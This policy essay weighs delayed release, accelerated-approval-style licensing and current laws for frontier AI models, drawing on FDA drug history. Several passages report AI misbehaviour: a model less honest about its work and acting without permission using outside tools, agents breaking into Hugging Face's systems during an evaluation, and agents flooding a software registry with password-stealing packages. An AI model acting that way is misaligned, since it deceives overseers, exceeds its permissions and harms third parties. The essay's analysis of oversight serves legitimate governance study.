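In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It confirmed on 28 September that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two respects: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

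OpenAI acted here on specific findings, whereas the problem with Sol was that estimates varied widely. OpenAI's comparison was also easier, because it could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor without accurately measuring how deceptive either model was. Errors common to both measurements would cancel out. This kind of comparison couldn't establish whether Sol was above or below a fixed capability threshold.

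The cancellation probably did customers little harm, since by mid-November Epoch was already testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI lost more, because it gave up a more capable product just before launch. Such decisions still depend on the company's willingness to act on its own unfavorable findings.

### Use inside the company

A developer can keep using a model internally while its release is delayed. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems did so during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so delaying a release would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging worrying activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the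 activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, treats internal deployment as a separate stage with its own tests and monitoring.

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far stronger than anything they sold, and that these models had been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees doubted that the strongest could ever be released safely. Some thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

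Anthropic's point also applies to the other three responses, because developers use their models internally under all of them. But during a long delay, the developer can use the model to help build the next one while outsiders have no experience of either, so the public may know less and less about the most capable systems.

A regulator would have to intervene earlier to address internal risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The June order lets developers consult the government about models still in development, but its 30-day review period is counted back from a planned release, so it never begins for a model that a company intends to keep for itself.

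### The drug-lag debate

Drug regulators have argued about the harm caused by delay for more than half a century. Before 1962, a US company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA found it unsafe or extended the review to as long as 180 days. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to show that a drug works and to wait for the FDA's approval, which in effect replaced a fixed review period with a hold until the drug passes a test.

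In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced fell from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year afterwards. He used earlier data to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and estimated the value of the missing drugs from the demand for new drugs. After subtracting what patients saved by buying fewer useless drugs, he concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

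Critics questioned how much of the decline the law had caused and how much the missing drugs were worth. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain, where the rules were looser, so regulation probably explains only part of the American decline. FDA officials argued that most of the missing drugs would have been minor. Demand is also a poor guide to whether a drug works, as flecainide shows.

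Later research supports faster review but suggests that deadlines carry risks. From 1992, drug companies paid the FDA fees and the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from the faster reviews and lost at most 56,000 to drugs that later proved unsafe. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons, although FDA staff disputed their data. A 30-day review of an AI model could similarly press reviewers to decide before they have enough evidence.

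Deaths that occur because a useful drug is still under review are hard to identify, since they look like any other deaths from the disease, whereas if a drug kills someone, the family and the doctor may be able to identify the cause. In 1974 FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt complained that Congress had often held hearings to criticise the agency for approving a drug but never, as far as he could find, for failing to approve one. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to delay too long.

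The harm from delaying an AI model can be just as hard to see. If attackers shut down a hospital through a flaw that Sol would have found, people are unlikely to blame the review period. However, an AI regulator may be under less pressure to delay than the FDA was. The companies that lose sales are few, rich and able to call the president, and their objections helped to cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30. A regulator's failure to catch a danger can also go unnoticed, because investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

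### Rivals and open-weight models

Like an access restriction, a delay prevents misuse only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. If a comparable model appears after g months, a delay of d months gives at most

min(d, g)

months of protection, while the lost benefits can mount for all d months. If g is about four months, as it was for the downloadable GLM-5.2, a one-month delay would protect people for its whole length, but a year-long delay would protect them for only a third of it. After that, attackers could use the downloadable model and strip out its safeguards, while defenders would still be waiting for the better one.

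The competitive argument against delay concerns commerce as well as security. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limiting US releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies develop and sell competing models. Competition can also lead a company to weaken its own rules. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Even so, if every developer had such a clause, one such release could lead them all to relax their requirements.

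Supporters of delay can reply that a developer four months ahead of its rivals can spend one month helping defenders and still release first. Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can train their own systems on its answers, so holding it back may preserve some of the lead. Competition is a much stronger argument against a delay of a year, or against one that defenders cannot use.

Developers could also agree to delay together. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if that holds back capabilities. WIRED reports that the June order made it possible for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to explore a similar framework with China. Such an agreement would have to cover developers that publish their models' weights, because a single downloadable model could end the protection that a delay gives everyone.

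## Accelerated approval of drugs

A regulator can also let people use a product while it waits for better evidence. Under accelerated approval, the US FDA approves a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, and the company must confirm the benefit later. The FDA granted 278 such approvals between 1992 and 2021 (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). Researchers can therefore count how often the early evidence was right, which nobody can yet do for releases of AI models.

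### How the route works

The drug has to treat a serious condition and normally has to offer something that existing treatments don't. The company first tests whether the drug improves a surrogate. The FDA then judges whether that improvement is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. If it is, the FDA can approve the drug, generally on condition that the company completes at least one confirmatory trial, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance* (2025) explains. If that trial shows a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't carry it out properly, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

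Each approval covers one use of the drug, called an indication. The cancer drug Avastin lost its accelerated approval for breast cancer but stayed on sale for other cancers.

"Reasonably likely" is a weaker standard than the one for regular approval. The FDA gives regular approval to drugs that lower LDL cholesterol because there is good evidence that lowering it prevents heart attacks. Accelerated approvals rely on surrogates without that kind of evidence, and the first trials are often small. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) examined 133 cancer indications that had since been converted to regular approval or withdrawn. The median trial had 130 patients, about two-thirds of the trials had no comparison group, and 84% mainly measured how many patients' tumours shrank. Tumours rarely shrink on their own,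 as *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) points out. A trial without a comparison group can therefore establish that a drug shrinks tumours, but not that it helps patients live longer.

### The HIV drugs

The FDA created accelerated approval in response to the AIDS epidemic. Patient groups wanted drugs that were still in trials, and approving them based on a surrogate endpoint was one way to provide them sooner, according to Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*. The 1992 rule already let the FDA withdraw a drug if the company failed to pursue its confirmatory trial with due diligence, as FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway* (2025) notes.

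The first surrogate for HIV drugs, the CD4 count, was a poor one. HIV destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so researchers checked whether a drug raised their number. In the Concorde trial, people with HIV but no symptoms took zidovudine either at once or only when their disease advanced. Early treatment raised CD4 counts, but after three years 92% of those who started early were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited.

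Researchers then learned to measure the amount of virus in the blood, which is much closer to the cause of the disease. In March 1996 the FDA gave accelerated approval to indinavir, which sharply reduced the amount of virus. A trial that began at about the same time added indinavir to two older drugs. Over a median of 38 weeks, 6% of patients on all three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on only the older two. US deaths from HIV fell by almost half between 1996 and 1997, as such combinations came into general use.

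In this case early approval saved lives, but the conditions were unusually good. The drugs had a large effect, and patients with advanced HIV became ill so quickly that researchers could compare deaths within a year. Regulators don't get results that quickly when a disease progresses slowly, or when the harm is a catastrophe that may never happen.

### Makena

Makena is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women. Of those who received the drug, 37% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA used premature birth as a proxy for the babies' health, which was the outcome that mattered.

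The company had started its confirmatory trial in 2009, before the approval. But once American doctors could prescribe Makena, few of their patients wanted to risk a placebo, so the trial recruited mostly abroad, largely in Russia and Ukraine, and finished only in 2018. Among the 1,708 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Babies whose mothers took Makena did no better either, with 5.6% dying or having a serious complication, compared with 5.0% in the placebo group.

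The company announced the trial's failure in March 2019. That October the FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven for withdrawal, and a year later the agency proposed it. The company contested the proposal, and at a hearing in October 2022 advisers voted 14 to one against the drug. The FDA withdrew the drug in April 2023, 30 months after the proposal and about four years after the trial result.

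Makena's defenders argued that the women in the second trial were at much lower risk than those in the first, so the drug might still help high-risk women in the United States. This objection was reasonable because the trial was run mostly abroad, but the American participants showed no benefit either. Doctors kept prescribing Makena during the dispute, even though its only large trial had failed.

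### Aducanumab

Aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm) removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted they would fail. More complete data from one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline by 22%, but the other trial found no benefit.

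In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and none said yes. In June 2021 the agency gave aducanumab accelerated approval anyway, because it reduced amyloid, and three advisers resigned. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Scans had found swelling or small bleeds in the brains of about 40% of patients on the high dose.

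Regulators normally use a surrogate when evidence about the outcome doesn't exist yet. In this case the evidence existed but was contradictory, and the FDA turned to the surrogate only after its advisers had rejected that evidence. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed drug companies, insurers, patient groups and other experts. The interviewees said one sign that an accelerated approval will turn out badly is this kind of use, as a "salvage option" for a drug that has fallen short.

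Later results partly support using amyloid as a surrogate. Lecanemab, another drug that removes it, slowed decline by 27% in a trial of 1,795 people. Those results were already available when the FDA gave lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023, and the agency converted this to full approval six months later. Biogen, by contrast, had until 2030 to report on aducanumab's confirmatory trial. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, would pay for the drug only for patients in studies, so few people took it. In January 2024 Biogen gave up the drug and ended the trial before it could establish whether the drug helped patients. The approval formally ended that November, according to IntuitionLabs' *Accelerated Approval Confirmatory Trial Status 2026*.

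### The 2022 law and later changes

In 2022 a government inspector general reported that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials past their original completion dates. Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act that December. The act lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval or within a set time afterwards (AgencyIQ, *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*). It also requires companies to report progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

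RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency will use these powers to set conditions, such as enrolment targets, no later than the day of approval. The agency's draft guidance of January 2025 counts a trial as under way if the completion date is realistic, the company is making progress towards it and enrolment has begun. The guidance sets no minimum number of patients, as Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* points out, so a trial could in principle qualify with very few.

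The agency also makes exceptions. In September 2025 it gave accelerated approval to elamipretide for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. The company had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher it would receive on approval, and it had until early 2026 to begin enrolment. A strict rule that the trial begin before approval would probably have kept the drug from those patients altogether.

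Companies have contested only three withdrawals. From proposal to withdrawal, the FDA took 11 months for Avastin's breast cancer approval in 2011, 30 months for Makena, and seven months for Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. The FDA used the new procedure only for Pepaxto. Three cases are too few to establish how much the law helped, and Avastin's withdrawal was fairly quick without it. These figures also leave out any delay before the proposal. The FDA had warned in July 2021 that Pepaxto might shorten patients' lives, two and a half years before it completed the withdrawal.

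The FDA can also act too abruptly. In 2025, after several patients died of liver failure, it demanded that the maker of Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, stop shipping the drug, without using its own withdrawal procedure. Parents protested, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for children who could still walk. The episode resembles the withdrawal and return of Fable 5.

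In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew an application for a lung cancer drug after the FDA told them that their data were insufficient for accelerated approval (Taylor, 2026, *Merck, Daiichi pull lung cancer filing after FDA pushback*). But stricter conditions on accelerated approval matter less if companies can avoid that route. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study which found that most adult cancer approvals of the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to further uses on surrogate evidence. The special duty to confirm a benefit doesn't apply to regular approvals of this kind.

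### The record

The most complete counts cover cancer, which accounts for most accelerated approvals. Tibau and colleagues followed 167 indications approved between 1992 and 2022. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) focused on 46 indications that the FDA had approved at least five years earlier. Du and colleagues counted only approvals based on trials without a comparison group, and they included very recent approvals.

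| Cancer indications | Converted | Withdrawn | Still unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 approved 1992–2022, followed to August 2024 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 46 approved 2013–2017, each followed for at least five years | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| 161 approved without a comparison group, to August 2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% |

The share of accelerated approvals converted to regular approval depends heavily on how long researchers wait. Liu and colleagues studied 129 indications granted accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. The FDA had converted 48 of them (37%), but it had converted 63% of the 46 oldest. Many of the trials had not had time to finish, so the 37% doesn't mean that most of these drugs failed.

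The same problem affects figures for speed. In the larger cohort, the median time was 3.1 years to conversion and 3.8 years to withdrawal, but these medians leave out every case that is still open, including the slowest. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time to conversion fell from 4.3 years for the period up to 2013 to 2.3 years after it, while the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Some of that drop may not be real, because a drug approved in 2020 could not have taken nine years to be withdrawn by 2024. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), a report from the American Association for Cancer Research, conflicts with that analysis, finding that conversions in the cohort of 46 became slower between 2013 and 2017. Withdrawals have become more common. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 after that.

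Many confirmatory trials still run late. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 overdue confirmatory requirements in January 2026, seven of them more than a year late. The median delay was less than five months, but the longest was almost five years.

The FDA often accepts another surrogate as confirmation, so conversion doesn't mean that a drug extends life. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, found longer survival in 34 of 102 conversions. Only 35 of the 102 had reported results on quality of life, and 14 of those showed an improvement. Liu and colleagues followed 46 older indications. The drug extended life in 14 of them and improved only quality of life in six more. Another 19 had shown neither benefit, and seven had no results yet. Some of the drugs in those 19 may still help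 patients, since trials often let people in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens, which hides part of its effect.

These counts treat every success as equal, but some approvals benefit patients far more than others. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 178,708 Medicare patients who took early-access cancer drugs between 2012 and 2020 gained about 76,000 years of life in total. Three approvals produced 68% of that gain. Fewer than half of the patients took a drug for an indication with a proven survival benefit, and 17% took one for an indication that later lost its approval. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

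A few very good drugs can therefore justify approving many disappointing ones. This argument does not apply well to frontier models, because their largest effects may be harmful. If one dangerous release could do more harm than dozens of useful ones do good, a regulator could judge most models correctly and still get a bad overall result.

### What separated the good cases from the bad

Starting the confirmatory trial before approval is associated with much faster answers. In the two studies by Tibau and colleagues, conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way and 5.6 years when it wasn't, and withdrawal took 3.8 and 7.3 years. This is partly because a trial with a head start finishes sooner after approval, and better organised companies may also start earlier. Whatever the reason, a head start serves the regulator's aim of shortening the time that patients spend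 on an unproven drug.

Recruitment gets harder once people can obtain the drug without joining a trial. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) gives an example from a different approval route. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, in 2021 and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. Four years later the company had enrolled 21, while the agency had identified dozens of cases of liver damage with a possible or probable link to the drug. Makena's trial began before approval and still took years, whereas lecanemab's had finished before sales started. It therefore helps if a company has nearly finished recruiting before it starts selling the drug.

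A deadline is useful only if companies face consequences for missing it. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, another drug for muscular dystrophy, because it raised levels of a missing protein. The agency did so even though key staff thought that only levels of at least 10% of normal would predict a benefit, and the drug had produced less than 1%. Its maker then missed the deadline for confirming a benefit, but the FDA did not enforce it, and the company still sells the drug.

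The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation has a stronger default. It lasts one year, and the company must apply to renew it, so a drug leaves the market if the regulator does nothing. Regulators nearly always renew. Of the 30 authorisations granted in the scheme's first ten years, 11 became standard ones, 17 were still conditional and companies gave up two for commercial reasons. Regulators had revoked none. They have since become more willing to act. The European Medicines Agency recommended revoking Ocaliva, a liver drug, in June 2024 after its confirmatory trial failed, while the FDA left it on sale until 2025. The European agency also recommended against authorising aducanumab. But it has no better evidence to work with than the FDA. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* found that 43 of 52 cancer indications on the US accelerated route still had no survival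 data when European and English bodies reviewed them.

In the larger cohort, approvals whose first trials suggested only a small benefit also had more than four times the odds of withdrawal. A regulator could therefore reasonably demand more from a company whose early results barely qualify.

All of these periods would be too long for a frontier model. At their recent pace, time horizons would double about ten times in the 3.1 years that a typical cancer drug takes to convert to regular approval, so the confirming study would have to be ready before the model's release and finish within months.

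### Manski's partial approval

Under the present system, only trial volunteers can get a new drug before approval, and almost any patient can get it afterwards. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) proposes that the number of patients who can get a drug should instead depend on the strength of the evidence.

Suppose the old treatment yields a benefit of a, the new one could yield anything from L to U, and a lies somewhere between. A planner gives the new treatment to a share δ of patients. If it turns out as badly as possible, the planner's regret (the shortfall from the best choice) is (a − L)δ. If it turns out as well as possible, the regret is (U − a)(1 − δ), because the remaining patients missed a better treatment. The first quantity rises with δ and the second falls, so the larger of the two is as small as it can be when they are equal. That gives

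δ = (U − a) / (U − L)

In Manski's example, patients on the old treatment for a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 years out of the next five. Nobody knows anything about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years, and the share of patients given it is (5 − 3.5)/5, or 30%. During the first year, 10% of patients on the new drug die. The other 90% will live between one and five years, so the new drug's average is between 0.9 and 4.5 years. Each later year narrows the range further.

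| Years of results | Possible average for the new drug, in years | Share of new patients who receive it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 5 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.90 to 4.50 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.78 to 4.42 | 35% |
| 3 | 2.64 to 4.36 | 50% |
| 4 | 3.48 to 4.32 | 98% |
| 5 | 4.30 | 100% |

The share dips after the first year even though the death rate was half that of the old treatment. The results ruled out the best possible outcomes as well as the worst, which slightly reduced what patients stood to gain relative to what they could lose.

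In its pure form, the scheme would assign patients at random. Manski suggests a more practical version in which the FDA would license the company to sell up to a certain quantity of the drug for a limited time. The confirmatory trial would run long enough to measure the real outcome. Perhaps once a year, as results came in, expert advisers would update L and U and the agency would reset the quantity. The company would earn some revenue in the meantime, which Manski expects would make longer trials acceptable. He leaves open how the scheme would affect drug development.

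The blog Healthcare Economist objects that a limited release would be hard to defend in public, because the government would be keeping a drug that may work from people who need it while letting others buy a drug that may be harmful. Insurers might also refuse to pay until full approval. Manski answers a related complaint, that similar patients would get different treatment, by pointing out that randomised trials already do this when nobody knows which treatment is better. The blog adds that no expert could say whether 1,000 or 1,200 doses is the right number. The formula produces a number only after the advisers have agreed on L and U, and a company would have good reason to argue for a high U.

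Manski also gives a version for when both options are uncertain. The share who get the new option is then its largest possible gain divided by the sum of that gain and its largest possible loss. With the invented payoffs used earlier for AI models, general release is 12 units better than delay if capability is low and 60 units worse if it is high. Under minimax regret, one-sixth of potential users (12/72) would therefore get the model.

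That calculation assumes harm grows in proportion to the number of users, as it does when each patient bears the risk of a drug. The assumption fails when a single user could cause a catastrophe. With the chances assumed earlier for misuse and theft, giving a model to one-sixth of ten million users would still leave about an 81% chance of at least one catastrophe.

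## Licensing a model on conditions

Manski's scheme limits how many people get a product, which gives little protection when one user could cause a catastrophe. A licence for a frontier model would have to control what people can do with the model and specify what the developer must do in return.

### The parts of a licence

The licence would first state which users, uses and form of release it covers. Selling access to a model on the developer's own servers and publishing its weights would need separate permissions. Publishing the weights would require a much higher standard of evidence, because nobody can take them back.

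The developer would then have to provide safeguards suited to the upper part of the capability range. How far up depends on the costs of the two errors. Suppose each step of missing protection costs k times as much as each step of unneeded protection. The cheapest level of protection, on average, is the one at which

P(capability ≤ level of protection) = k / (k + 1)

The developer therefore keeps adding protection until the chance that the model exceeds it falls to 1/(k + 1), which restates the earlier formula for the two errors. The trend in time horizons put Sol between about 12 and 144 hours. If that range is the middle 95% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the developer needs safeguards suited to a model with a horizon of about 94 hours when k is 9, and about 180 hours when k is 99. People who disagree elevenfold about the costs would thus disagree only about twofold on the protection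 needed.

The next condition is a confirmatory evaluation. The licence would specify the evaluator, the kind of tasks, the rule for marking cheating and the date of the report. Drug companies finish confirmatory trials sooner after approval when they start them before approval, so the evaluation should start before the model is released.

Triggers would widen or narrow the licence's scope when stated events occur. The licence would end on a fixed date unless the regulator renewed it, so the developer would have to argue for renewal. Europe's conditional drug approvals also expire unless renewed.

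### GPT-5.6 Sol under such a licence

The terms below are an illustration. Nobody proposed them for Sol, and the dates start from its actual public release on 9 July 2026.

| Part of the licence | Illustrative terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Anyone may use Sol on OpenAI's servers for ordinary work. Only vetted users get help with penetration testing or sensitive biology. OpenAI may not publish the weights. |
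| Safeguards | Suited to a model with a horizon of about 94 hours, in OpenAI's own tests as well as in the product |
| Confirmatory evaluation | An outside evaluator reports by 9 October, using new tasks of up to 100 hours |
| Widening | More users qualify for vetting if Sol scores below 40 hours under every marking rule and testers find no general jailbreak |
| Narrowing | The regulator suspends the affected use within a day of a general jailbreak, a theft of the model or a serious incident |
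| Lapse | Public access ends on 9 October if there is no report, and the whole licence ends on 9 January 2027 unless renewed |

The narrowing trigger would have applied within weeks. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that Sol agents took part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, although an unreleased OpenAI model was mainly responsible. Cutting off Sol's customers would have achieved nothing, because the agents were running inside OpenAI's own evaluation with reduced safeguards. The useful response would have been to suspend such evaluations until OpenAI had isolated them properly, but a licence that covered only the product would not have given the regulator that power.

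The October deadline would have ended public access to Sol even if OpenAI had done everything asked of it, because METR did not publish its results on longer tasks until 20 November, six weeks too late. A regulator could allow one extension when the evaluator is late, but it would do better to pay for the tasks before any developer applies, since evaluators can reuse them for the next model.

OpenAI had newer models by November, and each would have needed its own licence. A successor could start on its predecessor's terms during its own evaluation, provided it did no worse than the predecessor on quick tests. GPT-6.1 Astra would not have qualified for this early start, because OpenAI judged it less honest than the model before it.

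### What regulators can do now

Several laws already contain pieces of such a licence.

| Rules | What triggers them | Powers before release | Powers after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | No approval step, so no refusal | Demand information, test the model, require safeguards, restrict, withdraw or recall it |
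| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | None to refuse or set conditions | Fines for breaking the law's duties, but no withdrawal |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same compute threshold, from January 2027 | None to refuse or set conditions | Fines, but no withdrawal |
| US federal framework, as reported | A closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | A voluntary review of up to 30 days | None reported, though the government has used export controls |

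The EU has the strongest formal powers. Developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

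The Commission can therefore impose conditions on a model and remove it from the market, but it can't make a developer wait for permission. LawAI explains that the act clearly applies to models already on the EU market, but its reach over models in development, or used only inside a company, is less certain, so Stan's claim that the Commission can evaluate models before release is doubtful.

The duty to report incidents also has a gap. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, which lawyers seem to read as physical property. The Hugging Face break-in arguably falls outside all of these. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI reported the break-in but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public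 software registry with packages, some built to steal passwords.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That many staff might be able to oversee a few licences based on outside evaluators' work, but could hardly repeat the evaluations.

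California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. LawAI criticises the law for defining these incidents too narrowly. The theft of a model's weights is reportable only if it leads to death or injury, and the category for catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The office can't order a technical investigation or demand a follow-up report. The state is now considering amendments.

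New York's RAISE Act resembles it. The legislature's first version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have come close to letting the state refuse a release. The version that takes effect in January 2027 drops that ban but creates an office to oversee developers and requires them to report incidents within 72 hours.

METR's choice of marking rule could not have changed whether the EU or state laws covered Sol, because the main triggers in those laws are based on computing power. But compute triggers can miss some gains in capability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that developers were already improving models by letting them reason for longer in use, which adds little training compute. The EU act partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model on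 other evidence.

### The unpublished federal framework

At the start of August 2026, the White House finished the voluntary framework required by the June executive order. The known details come from people briefed by officials. Axios reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Officials from several agencies would take part in the 30-day review. Few employees would have access to the model during that time, and the secure systems holding it would keep detailed logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly final models, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems found.

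Axios also reports that the framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) confirms the exemption and notes that open models do not yet match the best closed ones. The exemption is defensible while that gap lasts, but it means that nobody reviews the only releases that can't be reversed. It also lets a developer with a leading model avoid review by publishing the weights. The EU act, by contrast, does not exempt open models that pose systemic risk.

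The administration has refused to publish the text. In August an official told reporters that being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast" it, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit for its release. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index). One of the exemptions it claimed for that document protects classified information, which seems to contradict the official's statement. Part of the text may refer to the classified thresholds, but that would justify redacting only a few lines.

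Analysts on the left and the right call the result licensing in practice. In June the Foundation for American Innovation described it as a "de facto involuntary" regime. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licence but that the steps add up to one, since the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and influences the release date. Both are right about the government's power. But a licence ordinarily also gives its holder written terms that hold for a set period, and someone to appeal to. As far as anyone outside the federal system can tell, developers have none of these. In October it was still unclear whether a developer could share a model with foreign governments during the review, which Conner (2026) lists as unresolved in *The Many Open Questions*.

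In a letter of 3 August, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked for much of what is missing. They requested the criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, and asked how companies can submit technical evidence, how long decisions take and how to appeal. They also want officials to distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, flaws that the developer can fix, and capabilities that are themselves unacceptable. This would have helped with Fable 5, where the two sides disagreed about which of these Amazon had found.

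### An FDA for AI

Some researchers want Congress to go further and require approval before release, as it does for drugs. Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sketches such a system for frontier models and lists reforms that should come first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a regulator with doubts could order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training instead of refusing approval, which makes approval in practice rather like a conditional licence.

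Carpenter and Ezell, who later worked on *Dark Speculation*, are more sceptical in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that drug-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly if a government copied it unchanged, partly because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely its harms are. They don't rule out an approval system, and they expect better testing and experience with other rules to remove some of the obstacles.

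The analogy is weakest in four places.

Unlike a drug, a model changes after approval. Developers update it, and users connect it to new tools that may let it do things nobody tested. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan for which changes it will make and how it will check them, and then make those changes without a new application. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the FDA's power to correct mistakes as strong, but notes that its monitoring after approval is weaker than its review beforehand. Most of these devices do one narrow job. A plan for a frontier model could cover the developer's own updates, but it couldn't list everything that customers might build with the model.

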